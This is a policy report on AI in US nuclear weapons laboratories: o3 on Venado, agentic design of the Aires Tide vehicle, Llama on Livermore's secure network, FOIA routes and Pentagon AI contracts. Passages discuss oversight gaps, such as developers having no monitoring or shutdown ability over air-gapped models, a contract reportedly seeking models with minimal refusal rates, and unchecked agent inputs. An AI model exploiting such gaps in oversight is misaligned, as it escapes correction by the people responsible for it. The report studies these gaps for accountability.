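
On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's latest o-series models on Venado. These "reasoning" models work through a problem in steps before they answer. The laboratory said it would move the machine to a classified network. It listed possible benefits in medicine, energy, cybersecurity and basic physics but did not mention nuclear weapons.

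OpenAI's announcement of its deal with the national laboratories described their nuclear security program as "focused on reducing the risk of nuclear war" and on securing nuclear materials and weapons around the world. The choice of model had not been publicly settled. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy o1 "or another" model in the series.

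The model weights arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025. According to Vox, they were for o3, and OpenAI representatives brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Those details were not public until Vox published Keating's article on 2 April 2026. Scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. The laboratory then moved Venado to the secure network, which cut off several scientific projects running on it. Vox dates the move to August 2025, while NNSA, writing on 28 August, said only that it had happened "earlier this year". Both can be right, but the date matters because the model could not work with classified weapons data until the move.

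NNSA and Los Alamos announced the classified installation on the same day in almost the same words, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said Venado was running o3, while NNSA said it was running the "latest o-series reasoning models". Outside researchers can look up how o3 did on public tests. The series name is much less useful to them because the series includes models of quite different ability. The laboratory evidently didn't consider the exact name a secret. NNSA may have wanted wording that would stay accurate if the model changed.

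Both versions of the release gave two examples of what Venado would now be used for, studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", and grouped the rest under "other pressing national security research areas". Both also said the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications". That phrase is not a reliable measure of the work on Venado, because Los Alamos had used it in January, before OpenAI delivered the weights. The examples in January were energy, new materials and quantum algorithms. By August the phrase covered "scientific and national security missions", with no separate figure for classified work. NNSA was much more exact about the hardware, which has 2,560 processors of one type and 920 of another.

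Keating's visit filled some of the gaps. He learned that staff use the model from their desktop computers, much as anyone else uses a chatbot, and that demand was overwhelming from the start. Officials had a reasonable security reason not to let him query it, since even a harmless question on a classified machine might bring up something secret. He would also have learned very little about how often the model errs from a few answers chosen for a visitor.

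The article is less clear about what data the model can reach. Vox wrote that it has access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons, but Grider also showed Keating a library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network. Vox described the results of more than 1,000 past nuclear tests as "training data" for AI. That could mean the laboratory has trained a model on them, or only that a model can read them when someone asks a question. The difference matters for security because a model trained on Restricted Data may retain some of it in its weights, and the laboratory would then have to guard every copy of those weights as a nuclear secret. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a factsheet seeking investment, proposed using the laboratory's weapons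 test data to "build frontier-class AI models", which suggests that training on that scale had not yet happened.

By then officials were describing the purpose of the work more bluntly. The factsheet said the work would speed up "all aspects" of designing, experimenting on and producing weapons. In September 2026 Williams wrote that the Genesis Mission would be used to "improve warhead designs", discover new strategic materials and shorten production schedules. He also wanted "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those the government already plans to build.

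Over 20 months, the publicly described purpose changed from reducing the risk of nuclear war to studying old plutonium, and then to improving warheads. This doesn't show that one model did all three jobs in turn. The first description, from OpenAI, was about the laboratories' nuclear security program; the second, from NNSA and Los Alamos, was about Venado; and the third, from Williams, was about Genesis as a whole. The uses may have expanded, or officials may have become more willing to talk about uses they had planned from the beginning. Outsiders can't tell which, because no one has published comparable descriptions of the same program or system at different times.

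### Aires Tide

The most detailed public example of AI in weapons work is Aires Tide, an 11-foot metal cone that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) announced it on 24 June, crediting AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. NNSA did not explain what the AI had done or name a model.

The laboratories disclosed more. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* says the team used AI to design the vehicle's internal structure, including where to put sensors and power equipment, and to improve its resistance to heat and stress. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected the AI to its simulation software. An engineer might ask for a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without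 overheating, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and present several options.

Another Sandia scientist, Siva Rajamanickam, co-leads the infrastructure work for Genesis. His biography and talk abstract, in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Siva Rajamanickam PhD*, credit "closed-loop agentic systems" for Aires Tide. These systems act through other software and use each result to choose their next step. The abstract also says that agents working on national security problems "raise issues that general-purpose AI infrastructure does not address", but doesn't identify the issues.

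This use is more demanding than asking a chatbot a question. If the AI entered the wrong air temperature when setting up the simulations, every option it presented could look safe, and an engineer who compared only the options would have no reason to suspect a problem. Someone would have to check the inputs. Readers can't tell whether anyone did from NNSA's assurance that the project kept "human judgment firmly at the center."

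Outsiders have to infer the model's identity from several sources. Williams called it "a frontier commercial AI model" in September. SIGNAL Media listed "OpenAI Version 3" among the project's tools, which is probably a garbled reference to o3. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026), a presentation given in April 2026 by a Livermore computing specialist, has a diagram that includes both "o3" and a "Genesis Mission Agent Container", though the connection between the two is unclear. Together with the Venado announcement, these sources suggest that the model is probably o3. The mosaic argument warns about outsiders combining sources in this way, but Los Alamos had already published the name o3 for the model on Venado.

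NNSA also presented the project as the first tangible result of Genesis, but Sandia dates the start of the work to October 2025, the month before Genesis began. The project may have begun as preparation for the program, or NNSA may have adopted a promising effort already under way.

NNSA's announcement of two successful flight tests in May left out the scale of the vehicles and the fact that one was not recovered. It said that scientists dropped "the vehicle" from 32,000 feet over Utah. Sandia, NNSA's laboratory, specified that the one it dropped on 19 May was half the size of the vehicle on display, and SIGNAL Media reported that the team flew two smaller versions and recovered one. A test can succeed even if the vehicle is not recovered, because these vehicles carried telemetry, and nothing suggests that the AI was at fault.

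### "15 times cheaper and seven times faster"

NNSA said the method produced Aires Tide "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". It gave no dollar figures and named no earlier vehicle for comparison.

NNSA's claim of a sevenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with Sandia's account. Sandia reported that the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, and that this would normally take about two years. That is about 4.8 times as fast. For a sevenfold speedup, the usual time would have to be 35 months. NNSA may have been comparing only the manufacturing, or using a different earlier project, but it did not explain.

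The reported savings may leave out the cost of design. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, said the team was "producing these vehicles in weeks, at 15 times lower costs than traditional methods". That sounds like the cost of making each vehicle once the design exists. As a hypothetical example, if a conventional vehicle cost $3 million to build and a printed one cost $200,000, the printed one would be 15 times cheaper, even if the laboratories had spent $20 million on designing it. To judge the savings, the public would need to know whether the comparison includes staff time, supercomputers and the license for the model.

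Much of the saving also came from 3D printing. The team printed the body in seven nested pieces at once, in less than six days. Sandia credited this step with significantly reducing time and cost, regardless of whether a person or an AI had designed the pieces. Turner said the AI spared engineers from setting up one simulation after another, and that with standard manufacturing the job "would take us forever".

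One way to separate the effects of AI and 3D printing would be to print a vehicle that engineers designed without AI and compare the time and cost. The reverse test, building the AI's design by conventional methods, might not be possible if only a printer can make the shape. In that case, some of the saving comes from using the two together, and any division between them would be arbitrary. The baseline also matters because Aires Tide, which Sandia created as a concept demonstrator "not for production", may have avoided some of the reviews and paperwork that slow an ordinary weapons program.

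Turner told SIGNAL Media that the team has data for comparing costs and times. NNSA displayed the vehicle itself at a public fair, so it could presumably publish a summary of that data without much risk. Until it does, the claim is decent evidence that the whole approach was fast and cheap, but very weak evidence of how much a frontier model contributed.

### The cloud built with Amazon

Six days after the Aires Tide release, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing environment for Secret/Restricted Data, built in collaboration with Amazon Web Services. It is the first cloud environment authorized to process such data across NNSA's sites. NNSA expects it to connect the laboratories with the production plants, give them shared design and simulation tools, and host the agency's first Genesis workloads.

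"Workloads" could mean frontier models, ordinary simulations or both. NNSA did not name an AI model or explain what access, if any, Amazon's staff would have. Its only statement on safeguards was a general assurance that design and production agencies would share tools "while maintaining boundaries".

The cloud could make the scope of AI use harder to follow. Venado is one machine at one laboratory, so an overseer knows where to start examining its use. If staff at many sites can run models in a shared environment, the overseer has more users and connections to track. An AI agent with broad permissions might also combine information that no single designer could see. Whether the cloud allows this depends on its access rules, which NNSA could describe in general terms without listing the files they protect.

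### Which questions have public answers

An outside reviewer would want to know at least nine things about the AI work. The official releases cover few of them, and other accounts add a little. A dash means the release does not cover that item.

| Question | Los Alamos, January 2025 | NNSA and Los Alamos, August 2025 | Aires Tide release, June 2026 | Cloud release, June 2026 | Details from other accounts |
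|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | "Latest o-series" | o3 (Los Alamos); "latest o-series" (NNSA) | — | — | Probably o3 for Aires Tide (SIGNAL Media) |
| Tasks | National security research | Plutonium aging, biological guardrails | Designing a flight test vehicle | Genesis workloads, unspecified | Internal structure, heat and stress (Sandia National Laboratories) |
| Number of users | — | — | — | — | Overwhelming demand, no number (Vox) |
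| Data reached | Classified network planned | Classified network | — | Secret/Restricted Data | Some highly sensitive weapons data (Vox) |
| Changed safeguards | — | — | — | Unspecified "boundaries" | Guardrails for national security use (Williams) |
| Test results | Earlier study of o1 mentioned, no results | Earlier studies mentioned, no results | Two vehicle flights, nothing on the model | — | Flights measured shock and vibration, no figures given (SIGNAL Media) |
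| Incidents | — | — | — | — | One of two vehicles not recovered, no link to AI (SIGNAL Media) |
| Reviewer | — | — | "Human judgment", no named reviewer | — | Company review of use cases promised (OpenAI) |
| Cost | — | — | "15 times cheaper", no amounts | — | $320 million for Genesis as a whole (Vox) |

Scope is the best covered of the three subjects. A careful reader can learn roughly what the models do and probably which one helped design Aires Tide, but not how many people use them. The safeguards are much less clear. Williams wrote that the guardrails were "specially configured", which could mean that the model refuses fewer, more, or different questions than the public version.

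The releases contain nothing about AI errors. Agencies rarely use press releases to report mistakes, so the omission is evidence of neither a cover-up nor a clean record. The lack of test results is more surprising, because Los Alamos wrote in both 2025 releases that it had worked with OpenAI to assess the reasoning of the company's models. If those studies used unclassified problems, the laboratory might be able to publish the error rates, and independent researchers could try to repeat the tests.

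### What Livermore tells its own users

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's public overview, *AI at LLNL*, adds only a little about Aires Tide. The laboratory contributed "AI-enabled payload optimization," modeling and simulation. The page emphasizes trust, validation and responsible use, but it also describes research in which AI agents build, run and troubleshoot programs on large computers under human guidance.

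The laboratory's technical pages for its own staff are much more specific. In a public bulletin, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced that it had installed Llama 3.3 70B in its Secure Compute Facility. Llama is an open-weight model, which means that its developer, Meta, lets people download the weights and run them on their own machines. The bulletin gives the model's exact version, the four Nvidia H100 processors it runs on, and the amount of text it can handle at once (110,000 tokens, or perhaps 80,000 words). Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) show that staff in all three of its network zones, including the secure one, have had general access to the locally hosted model service since April 2025.

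Commercial developers' models were available on a weapons laboratory's secure network about four months before NNSA announced the Venado installation. Llama 3.3 is less capable than the frontier models, and Livermore runs it without sending anything to Meta, but a public account of commercial AI in the laboratories would be incomplete if it covered only OpenAI.

A user guide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also sets out safeguards. Staff can use recent commercial models, including OpenAI's, through a managed service, but they may not put classified data into it. With locally hosted models, they may use data up to the classification level of the network zone. The default limit is 20 requests a minute, and access keys expire after 30 days.

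Staff who want to install another model must first work through a checklist. They have to record what they will use it for and what data it will process, then check where it came from, how its developer trained it and whether its files could contain harmful code. If the model can operate other software, the guide recommends giving it as few permissions as possible and having a person approve any destructive action.

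These pages weaken the argument that such facts are too sensitive to release. They show that the name, version and hardware can be published for at least one model, along with general rules for using it. Westlund's slides include a diagram of a login system that lets users cross network boundaries to reach their applications. That diagram looks more useful to an intruder than a count of AI users would be. Livermore presumably reviewed the slides before releasing them and judged the risk acceptable.

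But the pages exist to help people use the computers. They don't show how many weapons designers use Llama, what they ask it or how often it is wrong. Livermore also warns that its models can change at any time, so an old bulletin may not describe the current system.

### Routine reports and the AI inventory

Press releases and user guides appear when someone chooses to write them, but the government publishes other documents on a schedule. NNSA sends Congress a Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan, whose public version describes warhead programs, facilities and expected costs over about 25 years. It also sends an annual budget request, which includes funding for Advanced Simulation and Computing, the program that pays for much of the laboratories' computing.

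These documents help readers track funding and priorities from year to year, which is difficult with press releases. Because they are mainly plans and requests for funds, they are unlikely to include a model's error rate or a log of incidents. A budget line for computing also may not show what a laboratory pays a particular AI company. The contract documents would be a better source for that.

The AI use-case inventory seems to be the publication designed for this purpose. In December 2020, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to list their uses of AI and share the lists with the public. Congress wrote an inventory requirement into law two years later. DOE publishes an inventory under these rules, and it could in principle cover much of what outsiders want to know about scope.

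Most of the relevant work is exempt from these rules. The 2020 order excludes AI in national security systems, as does M-25-21, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on federal AI use. Federal law defines these systems to include any that must at all times protect information classified under an executive order or an act of Congress. That information includes Restricted Data, so a computer that handles it, such as Venado, would be exempt.

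As a result, DOE may have to list a chatbot on a laboratory's ordinary network but does not have to list the same model on a classified machine. At Livermore, the inventory could include the managed service for unclassified work and omit Llama in the secure zone. It would be a mistake to conclude from the number of entries that the weapons programs make little use of AI.

The exemption is also broader than secrecy requires, because it depends on where a model runs, not on whether a particular fact about it is secret. The number of people using o3 on Venado might be safe to publish, but DOE doesn't have to include it or explain the omission. The exemption doesn't forbid reporting, so DOE could still add a line on classified use if its classification officials approved the wording.

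The Biden administration tried to govern the exempt systems separately. In October 2024 it issued a national security memorandum on AI and a framework for managing the risks. The framework required agencies, including DOE, to keep an annual inventory of high-impact AI uses in national security systems and to apply minimum safeguards such as testing and human oversight. Its list of high-impact uses included designing and testing certain nuclear materials and devices. But the wording focused on things that might unintentionally become weapons, so it fits deliberate warhead design awkwardly.

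The framework's standing became uncertain in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the memorandum. He also told his advisers to review the policies that came from the order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own. Those instructions did not themselves repeal the framework, so whether it still binds NNSA depends on the review's outcome.

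Whether the framework is fully in force matters less to the public than to the laboratories. The framework required agencies to report their high-impact uses of AI to the President's national security adviser. Even in full force, it would strengthen oversight within the executive branch, but DOE would not have to publish its list of classified uses.

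## What records requests and lawsuits can obtain

DOE may leave classified AI uses out of its public inventory, but anyone can request records about them. FOIA gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Requesters don't have to say why they want a record, and they can sue if the agency refuses or takes too long.

FOIA covers only records that already exist. Suppose a reporter asks NNSA for the agreement under which o3 runs on Venado, monthly figures on its use, and any reports of wrong answers. If nobody at Los Alamos records wrong answers, NNSA doesn't have to start doing so, and that part of the request will produce nothing. The reporter does better to ask for documents that someone has probably written, such as a license, an invoice or a test report.

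### How a request moves through DOE

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) is a good model, though it concerns a different AI program. The nonprofit lists the records it wants, asks for expedited handling and a fee waiver, and offers to pay up to $100 if the agency refuses the waiver. It also asks for an index describing each withheld record and the legal reason for withholding it. Lawyers call this a Vaughn index, after a 1973 court case. Agencies usually don't have to produce one until someone sues.

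The law gives an agency 10 calendar days to decide whether to expedite a request and 20 working days to answer it. The Department of Energy (DOE) often misses both deadlines. In fiscal year 2025 it took an average of 19.47 days to decide whether to expedite a request, according to its *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Officer Report* (2026). Even simple requests took more than 20 working days on average. DOE received 4,853 requests that year and ended it with 2,277 backlogged, which it attributed mainly to staff turnover and a rise in requests. AI has added to the load, since one person can now submit more than 150 AI-written requests within minutes.

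DOE has also tried to clear the backlog by asking people who filed before October 2024 whether they still wanted an answer, and it closed many older requests as a result. Reporters with old requests therefore have reason to watch for these letters.

Once staff find a record, DOE asks the office that holds it to explain what harm its release would cause. A FOIA analyst and the department's lawyers review the explanation, and the lawyers must agree to every withholding. DOE says it releases the record if nobody can identify a justifiable harm. This is a sensible protection against withholding records out of embarrassment, but the explanation may come from the weapons program whose mistake the record describes, and the lawyers may not know enough about warheads to challenge it.

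The department doesn't track how often it refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists (a "Glomar response"), so outsiders can't tell whether the practice is rare.

A requester who loses can appeal within DOE. The department received 66 appeals in fiscal 2025 and had only six overdue at the end of the year. It decides most appeals over unclassified records within 20 working days, but the oldest appeals tend to involve classified records that other agencies must also review. If the appeal fails, the requester can sue in federal court, and if DOE misses its 20-day deadline, the requester can usually sue without appealing first. The judge reviews the decision anew and the agency must justify each withholding, but judges generally defer to officials' predictions about harm to national security.

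### The exemptions that matter most

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order, which would include many military secrets in a laboratory's files. A judge can let the government withhold more under this exemption even after an earlier ruling. The Department of Justice's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026) summarizes a suit over a two-page list of any security clearances that Elon Musk held. After an October opinion in the case, the government asked to omit more of the second page "to protect national security interests", and the judge agreed in March 2026.

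Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires the government to withhold. Restricted Data falls under it because the Atomic Energy Act makes that information secret. FOIA's requirement that an agency foresee harm from release doesn't apply to such information, so the reporter can't win by arguing that publication would be harmless. The Atomic Energy Act also lets DOE withhold some unclassified information, including certain security measures at nuclear facilities. An account of the model's safeguards could therefore stay secret even if it contained nothing classified.

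Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court broadened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Many courts had previously required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Information now qualifies if the company customarily keeps it private, at least when the government promised to do the same. DOE normally asks the company for its views before releasing such material, and the company can sue to block the release. OpenAI could object to the release of its detailed prices or of a description of how it changed the model's guardrails. It would have a weaker claim over an error rate that NNSA measured itself.

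When part of a document is exempt, the agency must delete that part and release whatever else it can reasonably separate. Suppose an incident report states that o3 gave the wrong density for a named component in March and that a reviewer caught the mistake the next day. If the agency deleted the component's name and the density, a reader would still learn that the model had made an error and that a reviewer had caught it.

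NNSA might make the mosaic argument that the date alone could help an adversary who knew what the laboratory was working on that month. An agency may also withhold everything if redaction would leave only meaningless fragments. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid a generative AI company more than $100,000, and when 404 Media requested the records, it received whole pages of redactions (*Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions*).

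### Records that belong to the operating contractor

The public can use FOIA to request some of Los Alamos's records, even though a company, Triad, runs the laboratory. FOIA applies to federal agencies, but DOE's FOIA regulation also covers records that a contract makes government property, even if only the contractor has copies. DOE staff in Chicago have trained contractors' employees at several national laboratories to search for such records.

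Under DOE's standard laboratory contract, most records that the contractor produces in its work belong to the government, but the contractor owns some, including legal files and many purchasing records. If Triad bought the license from OpenAI, its notes on the negotiations may therefore belong to Triad, and the reporter could get them only if NNSA had copies. Financial records that support the costs Triad charges to the government belong to the government, so the price should be easier to obtain than records of how the two companies negotiated it.

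Before filing a request, a requester can check the exact terms of NNSA's operating contracts for all three weapons laboratories. NNSA posts them, along with annual performance evaluations, on the Department of Energy's page of frequently requested NNSA documents. As of August 2026, the page listed no agreement with an AI company, but that doesn't show whether anyone has requested one or whether NNSA has refused to release one.

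### What a lawsuit revealed about the Pentagon's AI contracts

The fullest comparison comes from the Defense Department, which buys from some of the same companies. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the news site The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It obtained more than 400 pages and published its findings on 8 September 2026. The legal group hosts the documents on its website.

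Some of the basic facts were public long before that. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), named all four companies on 14 July 2025 and gave each contract's ceiling as $200 million. The Pentagon had already announced OpenAI's award in June. Breaking Defense (2025) reported then that the government had committed just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the ceiling, and expected the project to finish in July 2026. A contract's ceiling can therefore be a poor guide to what the government has spent.

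The lawsuit mainly added the agreements' terms to the public record. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four agreements have an "information sharing" provision. The companies may receive data sets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, comment on its AI strategy, and forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the forecasting arrangement a conflict of interest and said independent assessors would serve the public better.

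A similar clause in a laboratory agreement would be worth finding. Even if only the US government receives the model's output, as Williams wrote, the developer might still get test problems, briefings or error reports, any of which could help it improve a commercial product.

The documents include one contract for classified networks, which OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026. The contract provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". It also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all its text. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google's and xAI's deals. That is weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet produced the other contractors' equivalent documents for classified networks.

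The government also withheld descriptions of products and services that it had later added to the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A request for a laboratory's agreement with OpenAI could face the same objections, as well as a third, that the agreement contains Restricted Data.

OpenAI has published some terms of the same deal. In an update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has also announced agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks. So the parties to a classified deployment and some of the limits on it are not always too sensitive to disclose.

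### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested document in the release concerns how often a model should decline requests as a safeguard. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003 called for "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates".

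OpenAI said it had never agreed to that language. It said that the document was a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract leaves it out. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day.

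The government's answers changed within days. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard the confirmation. The lawyer then said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, a narrower statement than OpenAI's.

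Both sides' accounts support the finding that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department. Whether the wording was ever binding depends on the signed version of P00003, which the government had not produced when the article appeared. The February contract doesn't show whether it was binding either, because the government blacked out everything under the same heading about testing and refining the "Mission Models".

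The laboratories' agreement might likewise show what NNSA asked for in its "specially configured" guardrails. A reader would still need test results to know how the model behaves, because it may refuse requests more often than the contract allows. Anyone who requests the agreement should also ask for every amendment and signature page, which would make it easier to tell whether the document is a draft.

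### Requests about how officials use AI

The Intercept's reports on the contracts describe promises and planned work, but give no user counts, test scores or errors from the files. Other requesters have sought records of actual use. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, sued in 2024 for records on the National Security Agency's use of AI, according to its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024). In 2026 the news organization The War Horse sued after the Pentagon refused to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI tools, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026). The War Horse's request is closer to what an outsider would want from Los Alamos, though a general's exchanges with a chatbot are less likely to contain Restricted Data than a warhead designer's.

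Even a contract's parties and price can disappear from public records. Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon had removed public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million deal with ECS Federal. A defense official justified the removal by citing national security exceptions in federal procurement rules. Researchers who rely on public contract databases should therefore save copies of what they find.

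### A framework that was reportedly not classified

Protect Democracy's requests test how FOIA works when classification shouldn't be the obstacle. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. In early August the White House said the framework was finished, but would not disclose its contents or name the companies that had agreed to take part. Officials reportedly acknowledged that it was not classified.

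On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text, the names of the companies and the legal basis. It requested similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which government and industry share information about software flaws. The responses are set out by El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, a sworn statement by the lawyer who sent the requests:

- The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. It gave no date.
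- The Office of Science and Technology Policy said it couldn't accept a request sent as an attachment and asked El-Mallawany to paste the text into an email.
- The Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not acknowledge the requests.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order that would speed up the release. No agency had produced a record by then, but that alone proves little because the ordinary 20 working days had not quite run out. The stronger complaint is that three of the agencies had missed the 10-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite. One of them, the Office of the National Cyber Director, was still new to the process, since Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) cites FOIA regulations that the office had only proposed in March.

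Timing mattered because GOLD EAGLE relies on a cybersecurity law that was due to expire on 30 September, and Congress was about to consider renewing it. Even complete records might have been too late to affect the vote if they arrived in 2027. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation has noted that the Pentagon's oldest pending request is nearly 4,400 days old, or about 12 years. Delay could be just as damaging at the weapons laboratories because developers replace their models often. Test results for o3 released after three years might describe a model that designers no longer used.

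### What a request to NNSA would probably produce

The reporter's best chance is the agreement for o3. NNSA could hardly argue that the parties are secret after announcing the installation, and the signing date should reveal nothing about a warhead. The total price is a reasonable target too, although OpenAI might fight the release of a detailed price list. The Pentagon's contracts suggest that some terms would also come out, such as the developer's general duties and what each side must share with the other. The government would be most likely to black out the sections on testing and oversight, which would be the most useful to outside researchers.

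It is harder to predict whether a request would obtain monthly usage figures. If Los Alamos compiles them, they are probably government property, and a single total for all users would be easy to separate from anything secret. NNSA would then have to justify withholding the number itself. It could much more easily defend withholding a breakdown by weapons program as classified. Similarly, if DOE compiled an internal list of high-impact AI uses under the Biden-era framework, the number of entries might be releasable even if every description was exempt.

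Requesters probably can't obtain most of the detailed records of tasks. A designer's questions to the model could reveal what the designer was working on, and reviewers would need a very long time to remove the secrets from months of conversations. Whether test results can be released depends on the problems in the test. A request for any unclassified results from Los Alamos's earlier studies with OpenAI would be a fair way to judge NNSA's openness, though OpenAI might still object under Exemption 4 to releasing any confidential information it had supplied.

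Reports of failures are the hardest records to obtain. They exist only if someone wrote the error down. If the report is on a classified computer and names a weapon part, officials have strong grounds to withhold at least some of it. To enforce DOE's ban on using classification to hide mistakes, the requester would have to sue and then persuade a judge to examine the withheld text in private.

Some of the evidence may not be in government files. If OpenAI's researchers wrote up a weakness in o3 and kept the report on the company's computers, and the government had no copy or right of access, a FOIA request would not obtain it.

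## What the AI companies know and may say

If OpenAI found a weakness in o3 after providing it to Los Alamos, the company could warn the public without waiting for a records request. Developers already publish test results and reports of misuse for their ordinary products. To do the same for the weapons laboratories, they would have to know what happens there and be allowed to disclose it.

### What a developer ordinarily sees

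Where the contract allows it, a developer can search an online model's logs for abuse, and it can correct a fault for every customer at once. Judge Rita Lin (2026), in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, described three protections on the public version of Anthropic's model, Claude: the company trains it to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity in real time, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

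One of Anthropic's monitoring tools came partly from the weapons complex. The company worked with NNSA and DOE laboratories on a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing and already runs on Claude traffic.

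When a model runs on an air-gapped machine, its training is the only safeguard certain to come with it. The laboratory could also install monitoring software, but the alerts would go to the laboratory rather than the developer. The developer cannot check whether the laboratory keeps its promise to follow the usage policy, and the model gets no updates unless someone carries in new weights. If OpenAI discovered that o3 sometimes confuses two units of pressure, it could tell Los Alamos, but only the laboratory could search its records for calculations that the fault had spoiled.

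Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon had labeled it a possible saboteur. But in a parallel case in California, the government did not rebut a sworn statement from an Anthropic executive that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model in an air-gapped classified system. Those systems belonged to Pentagon contractors. OpenAI's model runs on the laboratory's own computer, Venado, so that system is probably at least as closed to OpenAI.

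Developers may not know about the most serious uses of their tools. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he did not know.

A developer can still learn something about its model from the people who use it. OpenAI took part in an event at nine DOE laboratories where more than 1,000 scientists tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback for future systems. Designers at Los Alamos could give similar feedback to the OpenAI researchers with clearances who advise the laboratories. But if that feedback contained Restricted Data, the researchers would commit a crime by publishing it or sharing it with colleagues without clearances. An OpenAI employee could therefore know about a serious error while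 the team that writes the company's public safety reports did not.

### What they have said about the laboratories

OpenAI has said the most about classified work, though not always plainly. In December 2025, four months after NNSA announced that the model was running on a classified network, OpenAI described Venado as a shared resource for "complex scientific and national research challenges". It named all three weapons laboratories but did not mention classified data or warheads. It also said that follow-on agreements would define and govern future projects with DOE.

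Anthropic was more direct about the subject matter. In July 2025 it extended Claude to about 10,000 people at Livermore, and *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* listed nuclear deterrence first among the research areas that would benefit. Claude for Enterprise is normally an online service, so the announcement does not show that Livermore's designers used Claude with classified data. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) said Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks and the first at the national laboratories. Those are separate claims, and neither establishes that Claude ran on a classified computer at a weapons laboratory.

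Google and xAI have said less. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that scientists at all 17 DOE national laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories, would get access to its AI co-scientist, a research assistant built on its Gemini models. xAI signed an agreement to take part in the Genesis Mission and advertises custom models for national security customers. Neither company appears to have described any use of its models in classified warhead work. That could mean there is none, or that they are not allowed to discuss it.

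### Usage policies and their exceptions

OpenAI's ordinary usage policies, issued in October 2025, prohibit developing conventional or nuclear weapons, so a reader would not expect its model to help design nuclear hardware. They also prohibit national security and intelligence work "without our review and approval", which implies that the company can approve some of it. The policies do not describe what OpenAI approved for the laboratories.

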